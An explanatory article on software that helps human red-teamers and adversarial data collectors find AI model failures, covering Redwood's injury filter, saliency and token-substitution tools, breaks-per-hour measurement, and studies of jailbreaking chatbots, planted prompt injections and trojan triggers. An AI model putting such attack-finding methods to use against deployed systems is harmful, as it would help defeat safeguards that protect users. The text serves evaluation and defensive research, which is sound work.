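# Software tools that help human adversaries find model failures faster

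## What a human adversary does and where software can help

Human adversaries write or edit inputs to make an AI model fail. Developers hire them to test a model before relying on it and to collect examples for retraining it. In research projects, they are usually crowdworkers or contractors, not machine learning specialists. The work is called adversarial data collection when the goal is to build a dataset, and red teaming when the goal is to get harmful output from a language model. Software can take over parts of the job by highlighting the words that most affect the model's output, ranking replacement words, drafting whole examples, or proposing new attacks.

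People search for failures deliberately because random testing finds rare ones so slowly. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built for a story-writing program. Given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, the filter had to reject the fourth if it introduced a physical injury. People labelled 100,033 ordinary story snippets, each at least twice, for a total of some 200,000 judgements. They found injuries in 2,447 snippets, and the first version of the filter had missed two of these. Contractors who set out to fool the same filter needed about 20 minutes to find each failure.

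### The collection loop

The adversary is trying to make the injury filter fail, so the filter is the target model here. It reads a snippet and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the last sentence probably describes an injury. The adversary types a snippet in which somebody gets hurt and sees the score at once. If the text mentions a sword and a wound, the score is correctly high, so the adversary takes out the sword, has a bystander allude to the wound, and checks the score again. In Redwood's first round, an adversary could submit a snippet once the score fell below 0.05, if the adversary still believed it described an injury. In one snippet that got past the first filter, a character insists on being fine and a companion points to the character's hand. The last sentence contains no word for an injury, only the companion's exasperated reply that the hand is the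 only one left.

Seeing the model's answer immediately helps adversaries learn how it behaves. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues had each worker write ten sentences about the same paragraph while a live model predicted whether each sentence followed from the paragraph. They found that workers who stayed with one paragraph understood the model better and wrote harder examples. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) used the same loop with images. Workers asked questions about an image until the model answered one wrongly or they had tried at least ten.

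When a model appears to fail on a submitted example, the adversary may have misread the passage and the model may be right, or the case may be so ambiguous that no answer is correct. Other people therefore validate the example, and only a failure that they confirm counts as a break. Wallace and colleagues showed each example to three workers without the writer's answer, called in two more if those three disagreed, and kept the example if four of the five agreed. Nobody could both write and validate examples. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds on the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Their target models disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of examples, but validators upheld the writer on only 9.5% of examples, so about half of the apparent failures were not confirmed.

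The developers then retrain the model on the failures the adversaries found, which is basic adversarial training, and give the adversaries the new version to attack. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) takes its name for this cycle from a scheme for writing secure software. Ziegler and colleagues state that training on these failures makes a model less likely to fail in general only if they cover enough of the inputs on which it could fail.

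### Why people do the searching

An automatic attacker, a program that generates and tests attacks by itself, can try far more inputs than a person can, but it needs a way to check whether an attack has succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues point out that most automatic attacks on language models either use tasks with an automatic source of correct answers or make edits so small that the correct answer presumably stays the same. Neither approach works for injuries in stories, because there is no answer key and changing one word can turn a description of an injury into a joke.

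Redwood's definition shows roughly what a program would have to decide. A snippet counts if, on the most natural reading, the last sentence introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader had expected. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count. People can apply this rule quickly to ordinary text, where two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of snippets, but they disagreed on 10.2% of the snippets that adversaries had written. Adversaries push text towards the border of the definition, where a mechanical rule is least useful.

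Ziegler and colleagues saw a circularity in using a second language model as the judge, because if some model could recognise injuries better than the filter, it would make sense to use that model as the filter. They tried to avoid this by rewarding a language model for writing snippets on which two differently trained classifiers disagreed. This often produced harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and the generator tended to repeat the same few things. They kept no rigorous data on the attempt. The circularity matters less now than in 2022 for anyone whose target model is small, because a much larger judge is easy to find, though it still applies fully when the target is the best model available.

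The field now relies largely on automatic verdicts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 35 used language models as judges and 13 used human annotation. They then applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two small open models under attack. All eight agreed on 928 responses. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as real successes.

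The best of the eight evaluators matched the human labels well, with a kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Those labels came from a single annotator, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The language-model judge was GPT-4o, and a current model might do better. But part of the disagreement arose because evaluators define failure differently. Some count any response that does not refuse, while others require that the output could plausibly cause harm, and a stronger model cannot make that choice for the researcher. This is a strong reason to have people decide what counts as a failure, but a weaker reason to have them write every attack.

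### Why unaided people slow down

People hardly needed help in the early rounds. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a filter would classify as safe, with two attempts at each of five points. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the original filter, a classifier built on the language model BERT. The average fell to 2.56 after one retraining and 1.6 after another. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the newest one, but this made almost no difference because fewer than 1% of messages in those rounds fooled the new filter but not the original.

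Nie and colleagues recorded a similar slowdown, from an average of 199 seconds per verified example in the first round to 355 in the second. That comparison is harder to interpret because the second round used a stronger kind of model, RoBERTa instead of BERT, and allowed workers ten attempts per passage instead of five. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran 20 rounds with two groups of workers, who all started against the same RoBERTa model. One group faced that model throughout, while the other faced a version retrained after every round. The rate at which workers fooled the unchanged model stayed roughly level while the rate for the retrained model fell, so retraining explains the decline, rather than tired or careless workers.

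The injury filter also became harder to break. After adversarial training, unaided contractors needed 44 minutes to find each failure instead of 20. Ziegler and colleagues say they built tools because of this growing difficulty. They note that most earlier projects had chosen tasks so hard for the model that people could break it without help. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) turned to tools because of cost. They were testing a question-answering model already trained on adversarial data, and fewer than 2% of the examples that unaided workers wrote were valid questions that the model got wrong. Such a slowdown is a good sign for the model, but it leaves the next round of training short of examples.

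### Where software enters the loop

When the injury filter still rejects a snippet, the adversary has to work out which word to change and what to change it to. Redwood's interface had a tool for each problem. A saliency display scores each token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text) by how strongly it influences the output, and highlights the tokens with high scores. A token substitution tool offers plausible replacements for a token, ranked by how far each moves the model towards failure.

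These two aids only work once the adversary has a draft. A generative annotation assistant helps an adversary who doesn't have one by writing the whole example. In the version Bartolo and colleagues built, the worker highlights an answer in a passage, the assistant drafts a question for it, and the worker accepts, edits or rejects the draft.

The adversary also has to choose a tactic, a reusable way of producing breaks, such as implying an injury instead of stating it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose messages to send to a conversational shopping assistant, each with the name of its tactic and a sentence on what it might expose. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) recommends a simpler method, trial runs before collection starts, so that adversaries can form hypotheses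 about the model's weak points. This advice comes from one team's experience rather than a measured comparison.

| What the adversary must decide | Form of help | What the software needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Where to edit | Saliency display | Internal gradients, in Redwood's version |
| What to change a word to | Token substitution tool | A score for every candidate word |
| What to write from scratch | Generative annotation assistant | Nothing, or its answers to the drafts if the tool favours drafts that fool it |
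| Which line of attack to try next | Language model that proposes attacks | The conversation so far, for follow-up attacks |

An adversary's access to the model limits which tools they can use. Someone who can reach a deployed language model only through a chat window sees its text but not its gradients or scores, so they cannot use the word-level tools in the form Redwood built.

Tactics may matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. In the study by Dinan and colleagues, after the workers' average score had fallen to 1.6 points, the researchers had them reply within a conversation, where an innocent sentence can be cruel because of what came before it. The average rose to 2.89, even though the filter was newer and stronger. Redwood's contractors mostly found indirect injuries, even with ranked word lists. One of the researchers, using the same tool with different ideas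 about where to look, took about an hour to produce a snippet in which a character plainly dies.

Software can also help judge the results, which is riskier. Park and colleagues gave their adversaries a program that read each finished conversation and flagged possible failures. It flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, while the researchers counted 51 of the attacks as successful. On the flagged exchanges, people recorded the same type of failure as the program 96% of the time. We can't tell from the study whether people agreed with the program or deferred to it, but the figure is reason enough to hide such verdicts from validators.

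### Speed and range

Whether this assistance is worth having depends on how much faster people find failures with it and whether they still find the same range of failures. The measure of speed should count only failures that validators confirm, and include all the time the adversaries spend. Range matters because adversarial training can be expected to repair only the kinds of failure that people find. A tool that steered everyone towards a single tactic could double the number of failures found and leave the model's other weaknesses unrepaired.

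In a study by Park and colleagues, software aids increased people's success rate much more than the range of attacks they tried. With the full set of aids, 71 students working in 12-minute sessions against a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. Each student also tried more tactics, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5, but the number of failure types each one covered hardly changed. As a group, the students had already tried every tactic on the researchers' list without help. Six participants described being drawn into the style of the suggestions, one of them even when writing attacks alone. The counts of tactics and failure types cover attempted attacks, so they don't measure how varied the confirmed failures were.

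## Counting breaks per hour

The number of breaks an adversary finds in an hour depends on how long each attempt takes, how often an attempt fools the target model, and how often validators agree that the model really failed. Let t be the average time per attempt in seconds, f the share of attempts that fool the model, and v the share of those that validators uphold. The number of breaks per hour is then:

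R = 3600 × f × v / t

The adversary makes 3600 / t attempts per hour, and a fraction f × v of them become breaks. If adversaries submit every attempt, f × v is the validated model error rate, the share of submitted examples that are valid and the model gets wrong.

The figures below are an invented example of a team testing a tool.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per attempt (t) | 60 | 45 |
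| Share of attempts that fool the model (f) | 4% | 12% |
| Share of those that validators uphold (v) | 70% | 50% |
| Apparent failures per hour, before validation | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Breaks per hour (R) | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The tool makes people 2.9 times as productive at finding valid failures. If the team counted apparent failures, it would put the gain at four times, because that count ignores that validators reject half of the assisted failures but only 30% of the unaided ones. A tool can lower v because it picks suggestions for their effect on the model, and some edits fool the model by making the text ambiguous.

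Validation also takes time. If three validators spend one minute each on every apparent failure in the example, a break takes 40 person-minutes in total without the tool and 18.5 with it, which reduces the gain to 2.2 times. A team that can't validate everything can estimate v from a random sample. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) sent validators about 20% of the questions that their workers wrote for *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The sample has to include enough apparent failures from each condition. With only 20, an estimate of 50% would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

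What counts as an attempt isn't always obvious. Redwood's adversaries saw a new score after every edit, while an attack on a chatbot can take twenty messages. The choice affects f, the success rate per attempt, which makes f hard to compare between studies. It doesn't affect R, which is the number of breaks divided by the hours worked. Ziegler and colleagues didn't use attempts in their calculation and divided the total time spent rewriting snippets by the number of successes.

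When adversaries work together, breaks have to be counted per person-hour. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* multiplies the length of each session by the number of people in it. Each success took about 26 person-minutes for people working alone, 46 for pairs and 73 for groups of three, although the groups of three had only five successes.

The formula also needs the mean time per attempt, but many studies report the median. In their 2021 study of drafted questions, Bartolo and colleagues reported a median of 61.5 seconds per question for unaided workers and a validated model error rate of 1.86%, which together imply 1.1 breaks an hour. They also reported 4,863 seconds per break, which is only 0.74 breaks an hour. A mean of about 90 seconds per question would explain the difference, and is plausible if a few questions took far longer than the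 rest. The median still describes a typical attempt, so it makes sense to report both the mean and the median.

### Comparing work with and without a tool

When people choose whether to use a tool, those who use it differ in other ways from those who don't. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares users who attacked by hand with users who wrote programs, and acknowledges this selection bias, since someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes is unlikely to automate it. Random assignment avoids the problem. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned each worker to fool one of two models or to write ordinary questions, and gave all three groups the same passages.

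Separate groups work well with hundreds of crowdworkers, but with a dozen contractors, one very good adversary can distort the result, so it is better for everyone to work in every condition. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they compared four versions of their injury filter. Each contractor used the tool to attack all four versions in a random order, switching every day, and collection ran for 14 days so that everyone spent at least three days on each version. The researchers equalised the time spent on each version instead of the number of breaks, because contractors differed in which versions they were good at attacking. They compared assisted and unaided work in a separate, smaller experiment.

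When the tool itself is being tested, rotation can make it look less useful than it is, because an adversary who learns a tactic from the tool on Monday can still use that tactic without the tool on Tuesday. If half of the adversaries start without the tool, researchers can see this effect by comparing the first day's results separately.

Both conditions need the same target model and the same definition of failure. In question answering, Kaushik and colleagues counted the model's answer as wrong if its word overlap with the worker's answer scored below 40%. A different cut-off would have changed f even with the same people and software. Redwood, for example, lowered its submission threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002 when it compared filters.

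Instructions can change the result as well. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, using a language model as the attacker and varying only the instructions. Examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of the harm with lower ones. People may not react as the simulated attackers did, but it takes little effort to give both groups the same examples and definitions and to publish the instructions. The tool's manual can easily give one group extra examples, because any worked attacks in it teach tactics as well as the software.

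Adversaries always know whether they have a tool, but researchers can hide other things from them. Redwood rescaled the filter's scores so that contractors saw a threshold of 0.05 whichever version they were attacking. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which 40 red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of computing effort, in random order and without being told the level. In a test of a tool, it is most important to hide from validators which examples were found with the tool, because a validator who expects those examples to be poor may reject more of them.

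The clock should keep running while adversaries wait for suggestions or read them. Redwood's contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity or when they closed the page. Without such a cut-off, one long absence can distort a mean. Too short a cut-off would discard time that unaided adversaries spend thinking and make them look faster than they are.

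New users also need practice. *Atlas* (2026) reports a trial of an interface for understanding long records of AI agents' actions. Three of the 14 participants found it easier to stay oriented in the older interface, and two of them said this was because they were still learning the new one. A short trial may therefore underrate a tool that takes time to learn. Researchers can give people practice before the measured period and report the training time separately, since it matters to anyone planning a short project. In the invented example, counting an hour of training before ten hours of work would lower the assisted rate from 4.8 breaks an hour to 4.4.

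Breaks are rare, so estimates of their rate are often very uncertain. Unaided contractors needed 44 minutes per break against Redwood's retrained filter, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, or 0.9 to 1.9 breaks an hour. A tool's gain is even more uncertain because it compares two uncertain rates. If the invented team worked for 20 hours in each condition, it would find about 34 breaks without the tool and 96 with it, and the interval for its 2.9-fold gain would run from roughly 1.9 to 4.2. With five hours in each condition, the interval would run from 1.3 to 6.3. This calculation assumes that breaks are independent. In practice a few people find many of them, so the true intervals are wider, and researchers should calculate them by resampling people instead of individual breaks.

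### The choice of baseline

A tool's measured gain also depends on what the researchers compare it with. Contractors using Redwood's tool needed 13 minutes per break, which is about 1.5 times faster than the 20 minutes unaided contractors needed. Redwood's random sample turned up two failures in about 200,000 judgements. If each judgement took ten seconds, which is a guess, each failure took about 280 hours to find, and the tool was more than a thousand times faster than random sampling.

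A developer can use the first comparison to decide whether to hire adversaries, and the second to decide whether to give them the tool. Most of the thousandfold gain comes from people searching deliberately, which they can do without software. A claim about a tool should therefore rest on the comparison with unaided adversaries.

A third possible baseline is people who write ordinary inputs without trying to fool the model. In a 2021 study by Bartolo and colleagues, such a group produced a valid question that the model got wrong about once every 11,500 seconds, or 0.31 an hour, compared with 0.74 for unaided workers who were trying to beat the model. In that study, the incentive and live feedback together made the rate 2.4 times as high before any assistance.

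### How pay and submission rules change the rate

Pay rules affect what adversaries submit. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so a worker who fooled it every time doubled their pay. They paid the bonus without requiring validation, which gives workers a reason to submit questions with doubtful answers. To counter this, the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who had at least 20% of their validated examples judged wrong. In 2021 Bartolo and colleagues paid a bonus only for failures that validators had confirmed, which is the better rule for a study that counts breaks.

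Submission rules have a larger effect. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) accepted only questions that the model got wrong and paid $2.00 for a set of up to five. Workers fooled the strongest of three target models, a version of RoBERTa, 44% of the time and took an average of 686 seconds per set. If every set contained five questions, they found about 26 apparent failures an hour. In the 2021 study, where workers could submit any question and earned a bonus for breaks, unaided workers found fewer than one break an hour.

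The rule accounts for only part of that difference, because the 2021 target model was stronger and the validation stricter. But the times in the 2021 study suggest that a bonus alone is a weak incentive. Workers who could earn a bonus spent a median of 61.5 seconds on a question, only four seconds more than workers who had no model to beat. An adversary has to keep working on a passage until something succeeds if only breaks count, but can write five easy questions and move on if every question counts. A tool tested under the rule that counts every question may look useful partly because it gives people challenging questions they would not otherwise have bothered to write.

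Bounties can also change how long people persist. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes 127 paid red-teamers attacking OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a version retrained to resist attacks, with a bounty of usually $510 for each combination of task and system. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the retrained version. Their success rate fell from 36% to 12% per task and from 1.5% to 0.4% per attempt. The extra attempts partly made up for the stronger defence, so the drop in the per-task rate understates how much harder each attempt had become.

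A study that compares a tool with unaided work should pay both groups by the same rule. With a bonus for each break, people with a good tool earn more per hour, so they have more reason to keep going. A fixed hourly wage removes that difference but gives nobody a reason to hurry. Either choice is defensible if the researchers report it.

### Rates for recent language models

Most of these measurements come from small models that perform a single task. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, report a rate for commercial chatbots. They recruited 20 people from South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose students and graduates are stereotyped as less able. Participants tried to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful output based on that stereotype. Sessions lasted 45 minutes, except one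 that ended ten minutes early.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Each participant averaged 2.6 successes, or about 3.5 an hour. An attempt was a whole conversation, with an average of 6.7 exchanges, and took nearly 11 minutes, including time to document it. The success rate, f, was high at 63%, but the time per attempt, t, was more than ten times as long as in the invented example.

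Participants judged whether their own attacks had worked, and no independent validators checked them, so v is unknown. If validators had upheld between 50% and 70% of the successes, the rate would have been 1.8 to 2.5 breaks an hour. Choosing validators would be difficult. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, so outsiders might reject real failures as well as exaggerated ones. Participants had no software making suggestions, but they had 20 minutes of training and a sheet of optional prompt templates, which most of them kept open. They were paid a fixed $38 for a visit of two hours or more, so they had no financial reason to inflate their successes.

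Professionals found breaks at a similar rate in another recent test. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts tried to plant instructions in material that a model would read while carrying out a user's task. They submitted 2,894 attacks in 144 hours, and 386 worked against at least one of several models. That is 2.7 successful attacks an hour, at about $52 each.

The table converts published results into hourly rates for adversaries without software suggestions.

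| Study | Target model | Successes per hour | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, first round (2019) | BERT, judging whether one text follows from another | 18 | Validators confirmed the writer's answer |
| *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) | A model answering questions about images | About 15 | Validators confirmed the failure |
| Bartolo and colleagues (2021) | ELECTRA, answering questions about a passage | 0.74 | Validators confirmed the failure |
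| Ziegler and colleagues (2022) | Injury filter before adversarial training | 3 | Labellers confirmed the injury |
| *Render Before Reading* (2026) | Several language models that use tools | 2.7 | The attack worked on at least one model |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Commercial chatbots | 3.5 | The adversary's own judgement |

The rates can't be used to rank the models by safety or the adversaries by skill, because the tasks differed. Kim's participants had to get a chatbot to voice a prejudice, while Bartolo's workers had to get a specialised model to misread a short passage. A tool's hourly rate means little without an unaided rate from the same experiment, since five breaks an hour would be a large improvement in some rows and a large decline in others.

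### Workload

A tool might also make the work easier or more tiring without changing the number of failures found per hour, and tired adversaries work fewer hours or leave. The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), Hart and Staveland developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version combines the six answers into one weighted score, but many studies now leave out the weights.

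On a scale from 1 to 10, participants in the study by Kim and colleagues gave average ratings of 8.4 for effort, 7.0 for mental demand, 5.8 for frustration, 5.5 for time pressure and 4.1 for physical demand. Their performance score of 6.5 is hard to interpret. The questionnaire normally reverses that item, so a high number means people felt unsuccessful. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), for example, labels the top of the scale "Very Unsuccessful". Kim and colleagues state that higher scores mean a heavier load, but they also describe the 6.5 as "perceived performance", which suggests that a higher score means people felt more successful. Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing the wording at each end of the scale.

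There was no comparison group, so these scores can't show whether software would have made the work easier. The trial of *Atlas* shows how to test this, although its participants were reading records, not attacking a model. The same 14 people rated their workload with and without the new interface, and the median was 8.8 with it and 12.0 without it, on a scale from 0 to 20. The evidence for tools that assist adversaries is weaker. Redwood's contractors told the researchers that the task was much more frustrating without the tool, but this was informal feedback, not a score.

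Workload is also different from distress. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues reported considerably more distress after the session than before, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. The effect may be smaller for other adversaries, because the content concerned the participants' own identity. But a tool that triples the number of successful attacks in an hour also exposes the adversary to more harmful output, even if each attack takes less effort. Where the target model can produce such output, researchers should measure distress separately, before and after each session, and compare it between the two conditions.

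## Showing which words the model relies on

A saliency display highlights the tokens that most influence the target model's output. The software can find them by measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, or by deleting one token at a time and rerunning the model.

### Calculating the scores

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to an embedding is a second list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the output would change if the matching number in the embedding rose slightly. The magnitude of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, reduces this list to one score. If f is the model's output and xᵢ is the embedding of token i, then:

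saliency of token i = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

The deletion method compares two outputs directly:

saliency of token i = f(whole text) − f(text without token i)

Suppose an invented injury filter gives the sentence "The nurse bandaged his swollen hand" a score of 0.90, and each word is one token.

| Word | Gradient magnitude | Filter score without the word | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
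| nurse | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| bandaged | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| his | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| swollen | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| hand | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Both methods pick out "bandaged" and "swollen", but they rank them differently because the gradient describes very small changes to an embedding, and deleting a word is a large change. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose "swollen" has the embedding (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient (0.6, 0.25). The gradient's magnitude is √(0.36 + 0.0625) = 0.65. A magnitude is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the score. Some tools therefore multiply the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and add the results, which gives 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. This estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding were set to zero, and it is close to the drop of 0.20 from deleting the word.

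Scoring one word at a time can understate the importance of words that have a similar effect on the score. Deleting "bandaged" alone leaves the score at 0.55, far above the 0.05 at which Redwood's contractors could first submit a snippet. Deleting both highlighted words might lower it to 0.08. That drop of 0.82 is much larger than the sum of the separate drops, 0.55, because either word is enough to keep the score fairly high. The adversary still has to rewrite the sentence so that a reader recognises the injury, and saliency doesn't help with that.

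For a classifier, f is its score. A chatbot produces a whole reply, so the researcher must choose a number to explain. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a defence called Token Highlighter, which uses the log-probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing to a request. The defence finds the request tokens with the largest gradient magnitudes and weakens their embeddings before the model answers.

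In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) highlight input words to explain the difference between the model's scores for the first wrong token in its answer and for an alternative token that would have corrected the answer. They used a method related to the gradient method on open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. They could find a clean pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and concluded that the highlights were informative for some failures but not for all. Long inputs also make the highlights hard to use. In one of their benchmarks, inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens, far more than an adversary can scan for coloured words after every edit.

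### What access each method needs

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so this method is available to the model's developer and to anyone attacking an open model. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token. Deletion needs only a numerical score from the model, but it takes one run for each token and another for the whole text. A 200-word review needs about 200 extra runs each time the adversary changes it.

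An adversary who sees only a chatbot's answers can still estimate which words in a prompt matter by masking words and comparing the replies. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, replaced words with underscores and used a classifier to count how many replies showed the behaviour of interest. They generated several replies to each prompt because the same prompt can produce different ones. In one test, a version of the open model Llama wrote news articles from a ten-word headline, and the classifier labelled 8 of 10 as right-leaning. When the researchers masked "RFK", the count fell to 3 of 10.

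Scoring every word of that headline takes 110 replies. The scores are also noisy, because a frequency of 50% measured over ten runs is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Measuring rare failures takes many more runs, and Goethals and colleagues used 100 per prompt to study toxic output.

They then tested whether the words they had found could help with red teaming. A language model wrote new prompts around five words drawn at random, either from the prompts that most often led to toxic output or from the words that masking had identified in those prompts. The new prompts led to toxic output 2.3% of the time in the first case and 3.0% in the second, compared with 0.6% for the original collection of prompts. With 100 samples in each condition, the difference between 2.3% and 3.0% could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from starting with the prompts that most often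 led to toxic output, which doesn't require saliency. No human adversaries took part in the test.

Their evidence is better for words collected across many prompts. They picked 100 unused headlines rich in the 20 words most associated with right-leaning articles. OLMo, another open model, wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8% of them, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. An adversary might therefore find a list of influential words more useful than highlights on one draft. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) similarly argue that reading highlights one example at a time is tedious and doesn't reveal general patterns.

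### Trivia writers who saw highlights

The best-known use of highlighting by human adversaries is in Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which players interrupt a paragraph-long question as soon as they know the answer. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited people who already wrote questions for Quizbowl tournaments. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search-based system and 406 against a small neural network. They had no time limit, could submit questions that failed to fool the system, and competed for prizes.

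As a writer typed, the interface showed the system's top five guesses, where in the question it first answered correctly, and the words that most influenced its answer. For the neural network, the interface chose which words to highlight by multiplying the gradient by the embedding. For the search-based system, it highlighted the words that matched the system's stored questions. One writer saw "ellipse" and "parabola" highlighted in a question about conic sections and replaced the phrase containing them, and the system changed its answer to "sphere".

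The questions were much harder for machines but not for people. In the first round, the accuracy of a neural model that the writers hadn't targeted fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the new ones. Experienced players answered 89.7% of a sample of the new questions correctly, compared with 84.2% of standard championship questions. A stronger system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions written against the search-based system.

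Wallace and colleagues report no control group of writers who worked without the display. The ordinary questions can't serve as a control because their writers weren't trying to fool a machine. Skilled writers who saw only the system's guesses might have done just as well. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing clues that question writers use repeatedly. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was such a clue until the model recognised it at once. The highlights may have helped writers spot these clues, but the guesses and the position of the first correct answer would have revealed them too.

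A later version of the interface does not settle the issue. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, added tools that show similar existing questions and countries that rarely appear in them. Liu tested it on ten questions of his own, and the machine answered all ten correctly by the end.

### Film reviews and the correlation of 0.26

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowdworkers tried to make a classifier misjudge whether a film review was positive or negative. They could only replace single words, and they had to keep the review's meaning and grammar intact. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters.

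The interface showed workers saliency by colouring each word according to how much the model's confidence changed when a placeholder replaced it, and workers could switch the colours off. They fooled the model on 48.8% of 170 reviews, but independent raters judged that only 58% of those successes had kept the original sentiment. Workers took an average of 111 minutes each over four reviews, or about 0.6 sentiment-preserving successes an hour if none of that was idle time.

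The researchers stress that workers needed only 10.9 queries to the model per success, while some automatic attacks needed thousands. This count probably leaves out the queries the interface made to calculate the colours, one for every word in the review, so the comparison may overstate the workers' efficiency.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analyzed the same data again in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*. They found a correlation of 0.26 between the average saliency of the words that workers replaced and whether the attack succeeded, so saliency accounts for about 7% of the variation in success. There was almost no correlation (−0.05) between a word's saliency and its position in the order of replacements. If workers had replaced the most salient words first, this correlation should have been strongly negative.

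The 0.26 correlation does not establish that highlighting works, because a similar correlation could appear even if nobody had seen the colours. Saliency measures how far the model's confidence moves when a word is removed, so replacing high-saliency words should tend to move it further, regardless of who chooses them or why. A worker asked to disguise a negative review would probably replace "dreadful" without any help. Some reviews also depend on one or two strong words, which makes those reviews easier to attack and gives the words high saliency.

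The study offered the colours to every worker, so it couldn't measure the display's effect by comparing workers who had them with workers who didn't. Mozes and colleagues say they can't be certain that workers used the colours, yet they conclude that people "tend to utilise word saliencies", which is a stronger claim than their data support.

### Tests of whether people find faults

Other experiments have measured whether explanations of a model help people find its faults, though mostly with image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 faults called trojans into an image classifier. A trojan makes the model give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, such as labeling any picture containing a fork as a cicada. Because the researchers chose the triggers, they could check whether a tool had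 led people to the right one.

One study tested nine tools that synthesise or assemble images to show what triggers a given wrong answer. Groups of 100 people each saw the output of one tool, and another group saw the output of all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, they were right 49% of the time. No tool worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

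These were not saliency tools, and participants chose from a list instead of constructing an attack. The researchers tested 16 saliency methods without human participants. They gave each method images that already contained the trigger and measured how well its highlights matched the trigger's location. Most struggled to beat a simple program that marks the edges in a picture. Saliency methods also need an input to explain, so they can't suggest a trigger the adversary has never seen.

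In a follow-up, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other teams to beat the 49%. One team did, though style triggers remained unsolved. Two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers. Both used a comparison with a trojan-free model, which an adversary looking for natural faults in a new model usually won't have.

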